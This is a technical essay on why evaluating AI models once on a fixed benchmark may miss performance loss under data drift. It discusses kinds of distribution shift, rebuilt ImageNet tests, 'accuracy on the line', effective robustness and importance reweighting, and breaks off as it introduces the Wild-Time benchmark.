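# Evaluating AI models repeatedly on changing data, and what it shows about robustness

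## What one evaluation measures, and the argument for repeating it

Evaluating a machine-learning model means measuring how well it does some task. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, which is a set of test items that each pair an input with a correct answer. Developers tend to run their models on several benchmarks around the time of release, publish the scores and move on to the next model. This is called one-shot evaluation, because each model is measured once on a fixed test set. In repeated evaluation, the evaluator measures the same model at different times and collects new data for each measurement.

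People keep using a model for months or years after it is tested, and its inputs change during that time. Newspapers write about people nobody had heard of, criminals write new malware, and customers ask about products that did not exist before. This change is called data drift. A model is robust to a change in data if its performance falls little when the data changes, and it has temporal robustness if its performance holds up over time. Supporters of repeated evaluation argue that a single score, however carefully measured, cannot show whether a model has temporal robustness. Their argument combines several claims, some nearly true by definition and others testable by experiment, and separating them takes a little statistics.

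### A score is an estimate

Take a program that sorts a company's incoming e-mails into complaints, orders and questions. The company tests it on a thousand e-mails, but what it cares about is the whole stream that those thousand came from. A distribution, here P₀, describes such a stream: every possible pair of an input x and its correct answer y, together with how often the pair occurs. A loss function attaches a penalty to each answer that the model f gives, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss over the stream:

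R₀ = E[loss(y, f(x))], for (x, y) drawn from P₀

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the risk R₀ is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 − R₀. Nobody has the whole stream, so the evaluator estimates R₀ with R̂₀, the average loss over the n test items. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes classical evaluation this way before examining what happens when P₀ changes.

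Suppose it does, and next year's e-mails follow a distribution P₁, on which the model has risk R₁. The gap between the published figure and the one the company will live with has two parts:

R̂₀ − R₁ = (R̂₀ − R₀) + (R₀ − R₁)

The bracket R̂₀ − R₀ is sampling error, which arises from which e-mails happened to be in the test. It shrinks as the test grows. If true accuracy is 90%, a random test of 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), a little under one percentage point, so about 95% of such tests land within two points of the truth. With 100,000 items, the margin is about a fifth of a point. The bracket R₀ − R₁ is the effect of distribution shift, and it does not depend on the test size n. A company that tested its program on a million of last year's e-mails would know last year's accuracy almost exactly, but the size of the test would not help it estimate how much next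 year's accuracy differs.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) makes the same distinction in its advice to the US Department of Defense on testing AI models. More samples reduce the variance of a test result. But if the samples lack the variety of real conditions, the result is biased in a direction the evaluator does not know, and collecting more of the same does not remove the bias. The laboratory also warns that when scores vary widely from one new test set to the next, the model may be fragile, or the test sets may just be too small.

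Even the sampling part causes trouble in practice, because evaluators often publish scores without saying what those scores estimate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because the test contains only a sample of that population. In an analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. But the wider population is still P₀, so even a sound estimate of generalized accuracy does not extend to P₁.

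### How data shift

*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on correcting classifiers for new conditions, defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. Researchers classify shifts by factoring this distribution and asking which factor changed. They can write it as P(x) · P(y | x), the frequency of each input times the probability of each answer given that input, or as P(y) · P(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) tabulates the main kinds of shift in this way.

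Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while the right answer for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the program saw no cartoons in training.

Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequencies of the correct answers, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. The standard example is a disease that spreads in a pandemic. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, points out that a patient with the same symptoms is then more likely to have the disease. Suppose 80% of people with the disease have a cough, and 10% of everyone else does. If 1% of people have the disease, someone with a cough has a 7% chance of having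 it. If 10% have it, the chance is 47%, although the disease and its symptoms haven't changed. Anyone who learns the new frequencies can correct a model's probabilities for this shift with Bayes' theorem.

Concept shift, which many papers call "concept drift", is a change in P(y | x) itself, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden turn in the economy or a new loan policy as common causes in lending. An applicant with the same income and debts was a good risk last year and is a bad one now. The survey on medical images gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any method that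 learns from examples. No method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what counts as correct, because nothing in the old examples indicates the new answers.

### What else can change between two evaluations

If a model scores 91% in January and 84% in June, the data, the model or the scoring may have changed, so the drop alone does not prove that the data drifted.

Two results under the same model name may come from rather different systems. Companies that offer a language model over the internet can alter it after release. Many systems now being tested are agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, called the scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the number of agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, doubled in three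 and a half months, and that the additions included 17 new types of scaffold.

Scoring can also change, or fail to change when it should. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) deals with questions about live company data, where a stored answer becomes outdated as soon as the underlying records change. It avoids this problem by storing each answer as a short piece of code and rerunning that code at test time. Without a precaution like this, concept shift causes scoring errors, because a model is marked wrong for giving the current answer and right for repeating the outdated one.

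To tell whether a score changed because of the model, the questions or the marking, evaluators need to hold two of them fixed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of language models every day on the same hundred or so questions. With the questions and the marking fixed, a lasting change in the score suggests that the model changed. The paper also gives changing data and language as a reason for daily tests, but a fixed set of questions cannot detect those changes.

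### Two models and a change of mix

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a model's accuracy varies between kinds of input. In an invented example, model A gets 95% of common inputs right and 60% of rare ones, while model B gets 88% and 85%. Each model's overall accuracy is the average of its two figures, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | 95% | 88% |
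| Rare inputs | 60% | 85% |
| Overall, 90% common and 10% rare | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Overall, 60% common and 40% rare | 81.0% | 86.8% |

Suppose model A is 95% accurate on common inputs and 60% accurate on rare ones, while model B is 88% and 85% accurate. On a test with 90% common and 10% rare inputs, A scores 91.5% and B scores 87.7%. If rare inputs grow to 40% of the total, A falls to 81.0% and B to 86.8%, so B now wins even though neither model has changed and their accuracy on each group is the same. The two models tie when about 22% of inputs are rare. Each additional percentage point of rare inputs lowers A's accuracy by 0.35 points and B's by 0.03, so B is much more robust to this shift, which nobody could tell from the overall scores on the first test alone.

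Someone who had the scores by group could have predicted the change, because the top two rows of the table and a guess at the future mix are enough to compute the bottom one. This is a good argument for publishing scores by group, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends measuring performance on subsets because the future frequency of each condition is uncertain. Being able to predict the change this way is also an objection to the case for repeated evaluation, since collecting new data seems unnecessary if a breakdown of old results is enough.

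The answer depends on the kind of shift. To break scores down, an evaluator has to have thought of the right groups and have enough items in each. A test of 1,000 items with the 90/10 mix contains 100 rare ones, so A's 60% on them has a standard error of about five points. That is precise enough here, where the models differ by 25 points, but a group that makes up 1% of the test would have only 10 items, too few for a useful estimate. Some methods reweight old results to look for weak groups automatically. Subbaswamy and colleagues, who developed one, explain that an evaluator can change how often events occur in the old data but cannot learn how a model does in situations that the data do not contain. For example, records from an emergency department do not show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

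No breakdown of the old test results helps with concept shift. Suppose a new rule changes the correct answer for a random fifth of the common inputs, and both models keep giving the old answers. A's accuracy on common inputs drops from 95% to 76%, and B's from 88% to about 70%. Every old test item carries the old answer, so someone has to collect new items with new answers to detect the drop.

### The argument in five premises

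The case for repeated evaluation on changing data comes down to these claims:

1. A score describes the distribution from which the test items came.
2. The inputs that a model meets change after the test.
3. Nobody can work out the resulting change in performance from the first score, and the change differs between models.
4. Scores on new data reveal that change, provided that the evaluator can tell it apart from harder questions, leaked answers, altered models and chance.
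5. Past scores tell us something about future ones.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that evaluating models once is not enough. The argument depends mostly on Premise 3. If every model lost the same five points each year, a single test would still rank the models correctly in later years, and subtracting five points per year would correct their scores. The two-model example proves only that uneven losses are possible, and experiments are needed to find out how common they are among real models.

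Premises 4 and 5, by contrast, are meant to show that repetition would help, and advocates say less about them. If scores fall on a new test because someone wrote harder questions, the drop is not evidence about robustness. Without premise 5, a long series of scores describes only past performance. A buyer who picks the model that held up best over the past year is betting that it will also hold up next year, when the changes may be of a different kind.

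Goel, Rajani and colleagues gave an early and full version of the argument for repeated evaluation in *Robustness Gym* (2021), which presents a software toolkit for testing models that process language. They objected to treating evaluation as the production of a "static artifact" and wanted testers to repeat a cycle of deciding what to test next, building the test data and recording the findings. Their example of drift was a model that picks out the names of people and organisations in news articles. As new names appear, the model goes out of date, and a test on data from the training period overestimates its performance. They also found that in September 2020, only 6% of 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, came with any evaluation results.

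The toolkit builds small test sets, called slices, that each probe one thing. A slice may be a subgroup of existing data (short film reviews, say), reworded inputs, inputs altered to cause mistakes, or a separate collection of examples. In a three-hour trial with a Salesforce team that ran a commercial model for judging the sentiment of texts, Goel and colleagues tested 172 slices and found that performance dropped on 12 of them, by as much as 18%. This is decent evidence for premises 1 and 3, since the model had weak spots that its respectable average did not show. It has little bearing on premise 2, because nobody followed the model over time.

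In 2026, the argument for repeating evaluations centres on time. A live benchmark keeps adding test items that did not exist when the models it tests were trained or entered. The argument is now most explicit in live forecasting benchmarks, where a model must submit its forecast before the outcome exists. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two forecasting models that have the same average error of 0.42 on a fixed test, even though one degrades quickly when the season changes and the other stays reliable. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) does not treat any single snapshot of its own leaderboard as definitive. Government has come to a similar view. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, says that testing before release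 needs to be complemented by repeated testing afterwards. It also lists detecting drift among the unsolved problems.

Some of the enthusiasm for fresh test items comes from problems unrelated to drift. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that a fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the top score or as developers fit their models to it through repeated exposure. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, also makes a benchmark less useful. These problems make R̂₀ a worse estimate of R₀, and they would justify new questions even if nothing drifted. A benchmark can therefore have good reasons to refresh its items without providing any evidence about robustness to change.

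### Whether a benchmark is a sample of any real use

As a statement about statistics, Premise 1 is the safest of the five, but it assumes that the items were drawn from a distribution. That holds for the e-mails in the opening example, which were a random draw from a real stream, but the questions in most benchmarks are whatever the makers wrote, collected or paid for.

Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) examined this point using the language models of 2023 in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They argued that a plain average over test questions treats the questions as a random sample from the use that matters, which is generally false because uses differ between users. In their example, seven of twelve questions happen to be about mathematics, so the model that is good at mathematics comes first. To see how much this matters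 in practice, they examined between 8 and 14 models on each of four real benchmarks: two on commonsense reasoning, one on whether a statement follows from a text, and one on summarising news.

They first checked whether models that get one question right also tend to get certain others right. They shuffled each model's results across the questions, which keeps its average the same but removes any such pattern, and found that the real results clustered more strongly than the shuffled ones. Any test that mixes easy and hard questions will show some of this clustering, so what the clustered questions have in common is more informative. On ANLI, the benchmark about what follows from a text, the wording of the questions did not explain the pattern, but human annotators' notes on why a model failed did. For example, models tended to fail some groups of questions together because those questions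 needed arithmetic.

Siska and colleagues then weighted questions by their place in a cluster, which moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. They also drew 100,000 sets of weights at random. A model's score could shift by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on news summaries. The top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of the draws, while models almost never changed places on news summaries.

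The random-weight results call for some caution, because drawing weights this way is the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating sampling error. For a test of 1,200 questions and an accuracy around 60%, the standard deviation of the reweighted score is about 1.4 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 draws should lie some six points from the average. Shifts of the reported size are therefore about what chance alone would produce, and the roughly even odds of either model ranking first on ANLI mean that the two were nearly tied. The cluster weights are better evidence, though they don't match anyone's actual use either. The study does establish that the order of models on a benchmark can depend on a choice of weights that hardly anyone defends.

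Newer work on wording broadly agrees. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on paraphrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks compare models reasonably well but overstate their absolute performance. That may be tolerable for someone choosing between two models, but not for someone who needs to know whether 5% or 15% of answers will be wrong.

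One way to make premise 1 hold is to build the test from records of actual use. *RealClawBench* (2026) does this with sessions in which software developers worked with the agent OpenClaw. An automatic scorer could be built for only 12.9% of the cases that entered the process from an earlier period and 14.6% of those from a later one. *RealClawBench* reports that the mix of tasks after this selection differed little from that in the original logs, so the test items resemble the work they stand for in this case. The logs themselves also changed little between the two periods. Premise 2 can therefore fail over a short enough interval, and an evaluator who repeats a test then gets a larger sample of the same distribution.

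## How far a single score predicts performance on other data

In many experiments on image classifiers, a model's accuracy on one test set predicted its accuracy on a different one almost perfectly. This seems to contradict premise 3, which is that nobody can predict from a model's first score how it will do on later data, and that the change differs between models. If accuracy were this predictable in general, one careful test would be enough for many purposes.

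### Two rebuilt tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are sets of labeled photographs that served as standard tests of image classifiers for about a decade. Developers had tuned so many models on the same test images that high scores might have reflected little beyond those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

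For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original makers had used, and two team members did the labeling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team gathered photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is the image's selection frequency. The team then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

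Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. The order of the models hardly changed, though. The top ImageNet model dropped to third place and the fourth rose to first, but these two had started less than half a point apart. AlexNet, an early neural network, came 64th both times. A straight line was enough to calculate a model's new accuracy from its old one:

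CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are above 1, so a one-point lead on the old test became a lead of more than one point on the new test. The newest models lost the least accuracy, but they should have lost the most if models had merely adapted to the old test images, because they came after the most tuning.

The CIFAR-10 results appear to support premise 3 only when losses are measured in percentage points. The best model lost 2.9 points, while an older one, cuda-convnet, lost 11.0. Percentage points are a poor scale for models with accuracy near 100%. The best model's errors nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cuda-convnet's only doubled. Statisticians often use the probit scale for such comparisons. It replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the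 standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, both models lost about 0.45, so the shift affected them equally, and the difference in points comes from their different starting accuracies.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

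accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill, so each model's score on one test is a linear function of its score on the other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, all models lose the same amount on that scale. Their order can't change, because they differ only in skill. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that an image that is hard for one model is hard for all. That assumption fails for models A and B in the earlier invented example, because A was weak on the rare inputs that B handled well.

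The scores fell so far mainly because the new images were harder than intended. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet tests from the same Flickr candidates. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test for the images that workers picked most often, and 12 points lower for the matched images. Although every image had a correct label, the choice of images changed average accuracy by 14 points.

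*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then explained why the matching had gone wrong. Ten votes give only a rough measure of how recognizable an image is. Flickr candidates were generally less recognizable than ImageNet's images, so a high vote count for a Flickr image was more often due to luck. The paper compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which makes them look like two-headed coins. With 40 new votes per image, the average selection frequency was 85% for ImageNet's images and 81% for the chosen Flickr images. After correcting for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

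The classifiers therefore coped with new photographs better than the original result suggested. But a score can still be a poor predictor of the level of accuracy on new data. A careful team tried to reproduce the same distribution and missed by enough to move every score by several points. The old scores predicted the order of the models but could not have predicted this shift.

### Accuracy on the line

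Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined whether the pattern extends beyond rebuilt tests. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on a test set from its training distribution and another from a different distribution. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit scales and fitted a line. The R² of the fit is the share of the variation in the second accuracy that the line accounts for, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

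| Training data and first test | Second test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new camera sites | 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet, 0.536 for others |
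| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from several hospitals | Slides from another hospital | No clear trend |

The satellite images are the most serious evidence against premise 3, because that data actually shifted over time. The 162 models were trained on images taken up to 2013, and their scores on images from that period ranked them in almost exactly the same order as their scores on images taken at least three years later. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both scores but kept the same linear relationship between them.

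Predicting a new score from an old one requires knowing the line's slope and intercept, however. These differ from one shift to another, and nobody knows them until some models have been tested on the new data. An evaluator who has collected new labeled data could test a handful of models, fit the line and estimate the scores of the rest. This reduces the number of models that need testing in each repeated evaluation, but it still requires new labeled data.

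The relationship also does not hold in some cases. The tissue slides come from Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph their slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one, so the first score was almost useless for predicting the second. The result for random noise is odd because adding noise is a simple change. Miller and colleagues found that the fit between the two scores improved from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, meaning that the noise in different pixels varied together as pixel values do in real images.

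"Accuracy on the Line" also proves that a near-perfect line appears in an idealized setting, where two classes each form a round cloud of points and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. The proof requires the direction to be independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relationship can be far from linear. Someone who rewrites malware until it gets past existing detectors is such an adversary, so there is less reason to expect the line to hold for malware than for satellite photographs.

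### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a robust one should lie above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, made this into a measure called effective robustness. Write acc₁ for a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β(x) is the accuracy that ordinary models with a standard score of x reach on the shifted test. With the straight line for ImageNet as β, a model that scores 80% on the old test should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

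Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. It still does better on the shifted data, but only because it started 10 points ahead.

One study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Developers had built 86 of the models specifically to be robust, but most of their techniques gave no effective robustness on photographs with natural differences. Robustness to artificial changes, such as blur, carried over to these photographs little or not at all. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, which gained roughly 1 to 2 points of effective robustness on other photo datasets. The amount of data alone doesn't explain these gains, because two models trained on the same 300 million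 images had effective robustness of +1.1 and −0.2 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise reports that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution does not alter effective robustness.

Gains of 1 or 2 points can reorder only models that were already close together. Gains also don't guarantee a better model. Some models trained to resist deliberately altered images were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighboring video frames, but they were typically less accurate on that test than the ordinary models they derived from.

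Effective robustness is the part of a model's second score that its first score doesn't predict. Calculating it requires both scores, so even where the line fits well, evaluators need a second test to find the models that deviate from it.

Choosing test items because a model failed on them also makes the relationship between scores on the standard test and scores on the new one nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on the standard test scored close to chance on these photographs, and that scores climbed steeply for models stronger than ResNet-50. A benchmark refreshed by keeping the questions that current models get wrong is likely to show a similar pattern.

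### When a better score means a worse result

A model can get a high score by relying on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a classifier can do well by using the ground to tell them apart, but it will make mistakes on photographs of cows in a desert.

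Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that classifiers pick up such shortcuts even when they don't need them. They gave images of handwritten digits an extra feature that stood in for a background color. The digit's shape was enough to get every answer right, but the more closely the color matched the answer in training, the lower the accuracy when they reversed the link in the test. If some models rely on a shortcut more than others, the ones that rely on it most can rank first on the old test and last on the new one.

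Large comparisons rarely found this reversal. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier researchers had compared models that were too similar. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, they retrained the last layer of ten networks for one to ten passes through the data. Within most networks, longer training raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together using only the versions trained for ten passes, which is closer to what earlier researchers had done.

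Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships in four of five further datasets. In one, a small language model sorted summaries of research papers into 172 subject categories and was tested on papers from the training period and from another period. Versions of the model that did better on the training period tended to do worse on the other. Miller and colleagues' satellite-image experiment compared many separate models, while Teney and colleagues compared versions of one model, saved at different points in training and trained by several methods, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Teney and colleagues' result is a warning to developers who keep whichever version has the best current score, but it is weaker evidence about choosing between finished products.

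Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a partial clue to the right answer. When they added wrong labels with a probability of 0.5 and let the models memorize the training set, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy on the new one. A model can memorize a wrong label only by using details that are irrelevant to the task, and those details change in new data. In their simulations, more training data did not help and could make things worse, because it brought more wrong labels to memorize. The usual positive relationship returned without the wrong labels, and a weaker one remained when models did not memorize the whole training set. Half is an extreme rate of mislabeling, so the satellite experiment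 does not show that such reversals are common.

### Whether the benchmarks hide the failures

Since 2025 the debate has turned to the test data. Researchers use domain generalization benchmarks to find out whether models depend on spurious correlations. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that if higher accuracy on the old data always brings higher accuracy on the new data, the shift has probably left those correlations intact, and the benchmark doesn't test whether models depend on them. They derive the conditions under which a shift does expose this dependence, show that the pattern in accuracy disappears under those conditions, and find that most of the leading datasets still show it. They recommend looking for data from natural interruptions, such as a pandemic.

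*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, looks for failures inside datasets where accuracy on the old and new data rises together on average. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which items each model got right. They then searched the new data for a subset on which models that scored higher on the old test did as badly as possible relative to weaker ones. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The overall correlation was still positive because better models did so much better on the remaining images. The search also found large subsets of this kind in tissue slides, wildlife photographs and online comments, but only a small one among sketches of objects.

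A search for images that produce a negative correlation will tend to find some, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used separate models for the search and the final measurement. The negative correlation persisted, though it was weaker when the two sets of models came from different families of neural network. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the subsets found by the search are not just hard cases.

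The makeup of the subsets is harder to describe. One group of diagnoses affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays. A hospital could not easily tell from such a small difference whether its own patients were becoming more like the selected cases. If they were, the model that had looked best would become the wrong choice.

Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text and can classify photographs without training on the dataset in question, are an exception that matters for current systems. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found positive correlations of between 0.62 and 1.00 for these models, even on the selected subsets. They do not take this as proof of robustness, because such a model may have seen neither dataset in training, or both. Still, the clearest reversals come from classifiers trained on one narrow set of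 data, and it is uncertain how far those reversals extend to general-purpose models. The line therefore holds in averages over many benchmarks, but researchers still disagree about whether those benchmarks contain the shifts that cause trouble in use.

### Reweighting the old results

The line predicts one model's score from other models' scores. Importance weighting instead uses the model's own old results. Under pure covariate shift, the right answers stay the same, and so does the model's expected loss on a given input x, written ℓ(x). With p₀(x) and p₁(x) as the old and new frequencies of the input,

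R₁ = Σ p₁(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p₀(x) · [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] · ℓ(x) = E₀[w(x) · loss], with w(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

So the new risk is a weighted average over the old test, in which each item counts more if its kind has become more common. In the earlier example, rare inputs grew from 10% to 40% of the total, so each rare item gets a weight of 4 and each common item a weight of 2/3. Model A's accuracy is then 0.9 × 2/3 × 95% + 0.1 × 4 × 60% = 81%, the same as in the table.

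The weights depend only on inputs, so an evaluator needs new inputs but not their correct answers. This can save a lot of money when experts would otherwise have to supply the answers. A common way to get the weights is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the input's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

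Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted items determine the result. A weighted test of n items is roughly as precise as an unweighted test of n / E₀[w²] items, which is 500 for the 1,000 items in the example. If rare inputs had started at 1% and grown to 40%, each would have a weight of 40, and the 1,000 items would give about the same precision as 60 unweighted ones.

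Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new data must have had some chance of appearing in the old test. Suppose a fifth of the new inputs are of a kind that never occurred before, and model A gets 91.5% of the rest right. Whatever weights are used, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 73%, if it gets all the inputs of the new kind wrong, to 93%, if it gets them all right.

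Under concept shift, the method fails without warning. In the earlier example with the new rule, the mix of inputs stays the same, so all the weights equal 1 and the reweighted estimate for model A is still 91.5%, even though the model's actual accuracy has dropped to 74.4%.

Almost no photograph or text occurs twice, so evaluators cannot count how often each one appears. They instead weight each input by some summary of it. Images in the rebuilt ImageNet test were matched this way, with selection frequency as the summary, and Engstrom and colleagues showed that noise in the summary was enough to bias the result.

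Other methods estimate accuracy on unlabeled data from the model's behavior. One uses old labeled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of answers above that threshold on the new data is then the accuracy estimate. Another method measures how often separately trained models agree. All of these methods assume that the signal they use relates to accuracy on the new data as it did on the old. This assumption can fail when a model relies on a shortcut. For example, a model that relies on grass to identify animals may be confident and wrong about a camel in a meadow. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that they fail on datasets where groups arise from strong spurious correlations. On single categories of an image dataset without such correlations, five methods did reasonably well, with average rank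 correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. No method of this kind can detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs and the model's behavior are the same whether or not the correct answers have changed.

### Whether strong performance brings robustness

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) raise a more recent version of the objection for language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 versions, with changes such as new wording, different worked examples or a random string of characters. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer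 to all 24 versions.

Performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with chance. If a model were right 96% of the time, independently for each version, it would get all 24 versions right on only 38% of questions (0.96²⁴). The models were consistent far more often than that, which means their errors were concentrated on particular questions instead of scattered across wordings.

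The 92.4% figure pools all the datasets, and much of it probably reflects the contrast between easy and hard tasks. It is less helpful for choosing between models on the same task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%, a large difference even in this narrow kind of robustness.

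The finding has some bearing on drift, since people's wording changes over time, and a model that has mastered a task will probably cope with new ways of asking for the same thing. It has little bearing on other kinds of drift, because all 24 versions of a question have the same meaning and correct answer, and the measure compares the model's answers only with each other. A language model whose training data ended before an election may name the former president however someone phrases the question, so its answers would be consistent but wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that their conclusions may not extend to shifts that alter the meaning of the input.

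Premise 3 therefore holds more firmly for the level of performance than for the ranking of models. If one image classifier leads another by ten points on a good test, it will usually still lead when the photographs change moderately, so a buyer choosing between them may not need a second test. The old score alone isn't enough to tell whether the error rate will stay below 10%, although unlabeled new inputs may be enough if the correct answers have stayed the same. Rankings can also change when models rely on shortcuts that stop working after the shift, and they reverse in live forecasting too. The old test can't show which of these cases applies, because that depends on a shift that happened after the test.

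## How performance falls as the data move on from the training period

Many datasets record when each item was created, so researchers can simulate how a model would perform after its release. They train the model on data up to a certain date, then test it on held-out items from the same years and on items from later years. The score on the same years is what a single evaluation at release would have reported, and the later scores are what users would have got afterwards. These experiments test premise 2, that the data change after a test, and the claim in premise 3 that models lose different amounts of performance.

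### Wild-Time

In 2022, benchmarks of distribution shift mostly compared places, groups or styles of picture, and few followed data through time. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected five dated datasets with six tasks in *Wild-Time*. Their main protocol splits each dataset at a fixed date. For example, they trained a model to label American high-school yearbook portraits as male or female using pictures from 1930 to 1970, then tested it on pictures from 1971 to 2013.

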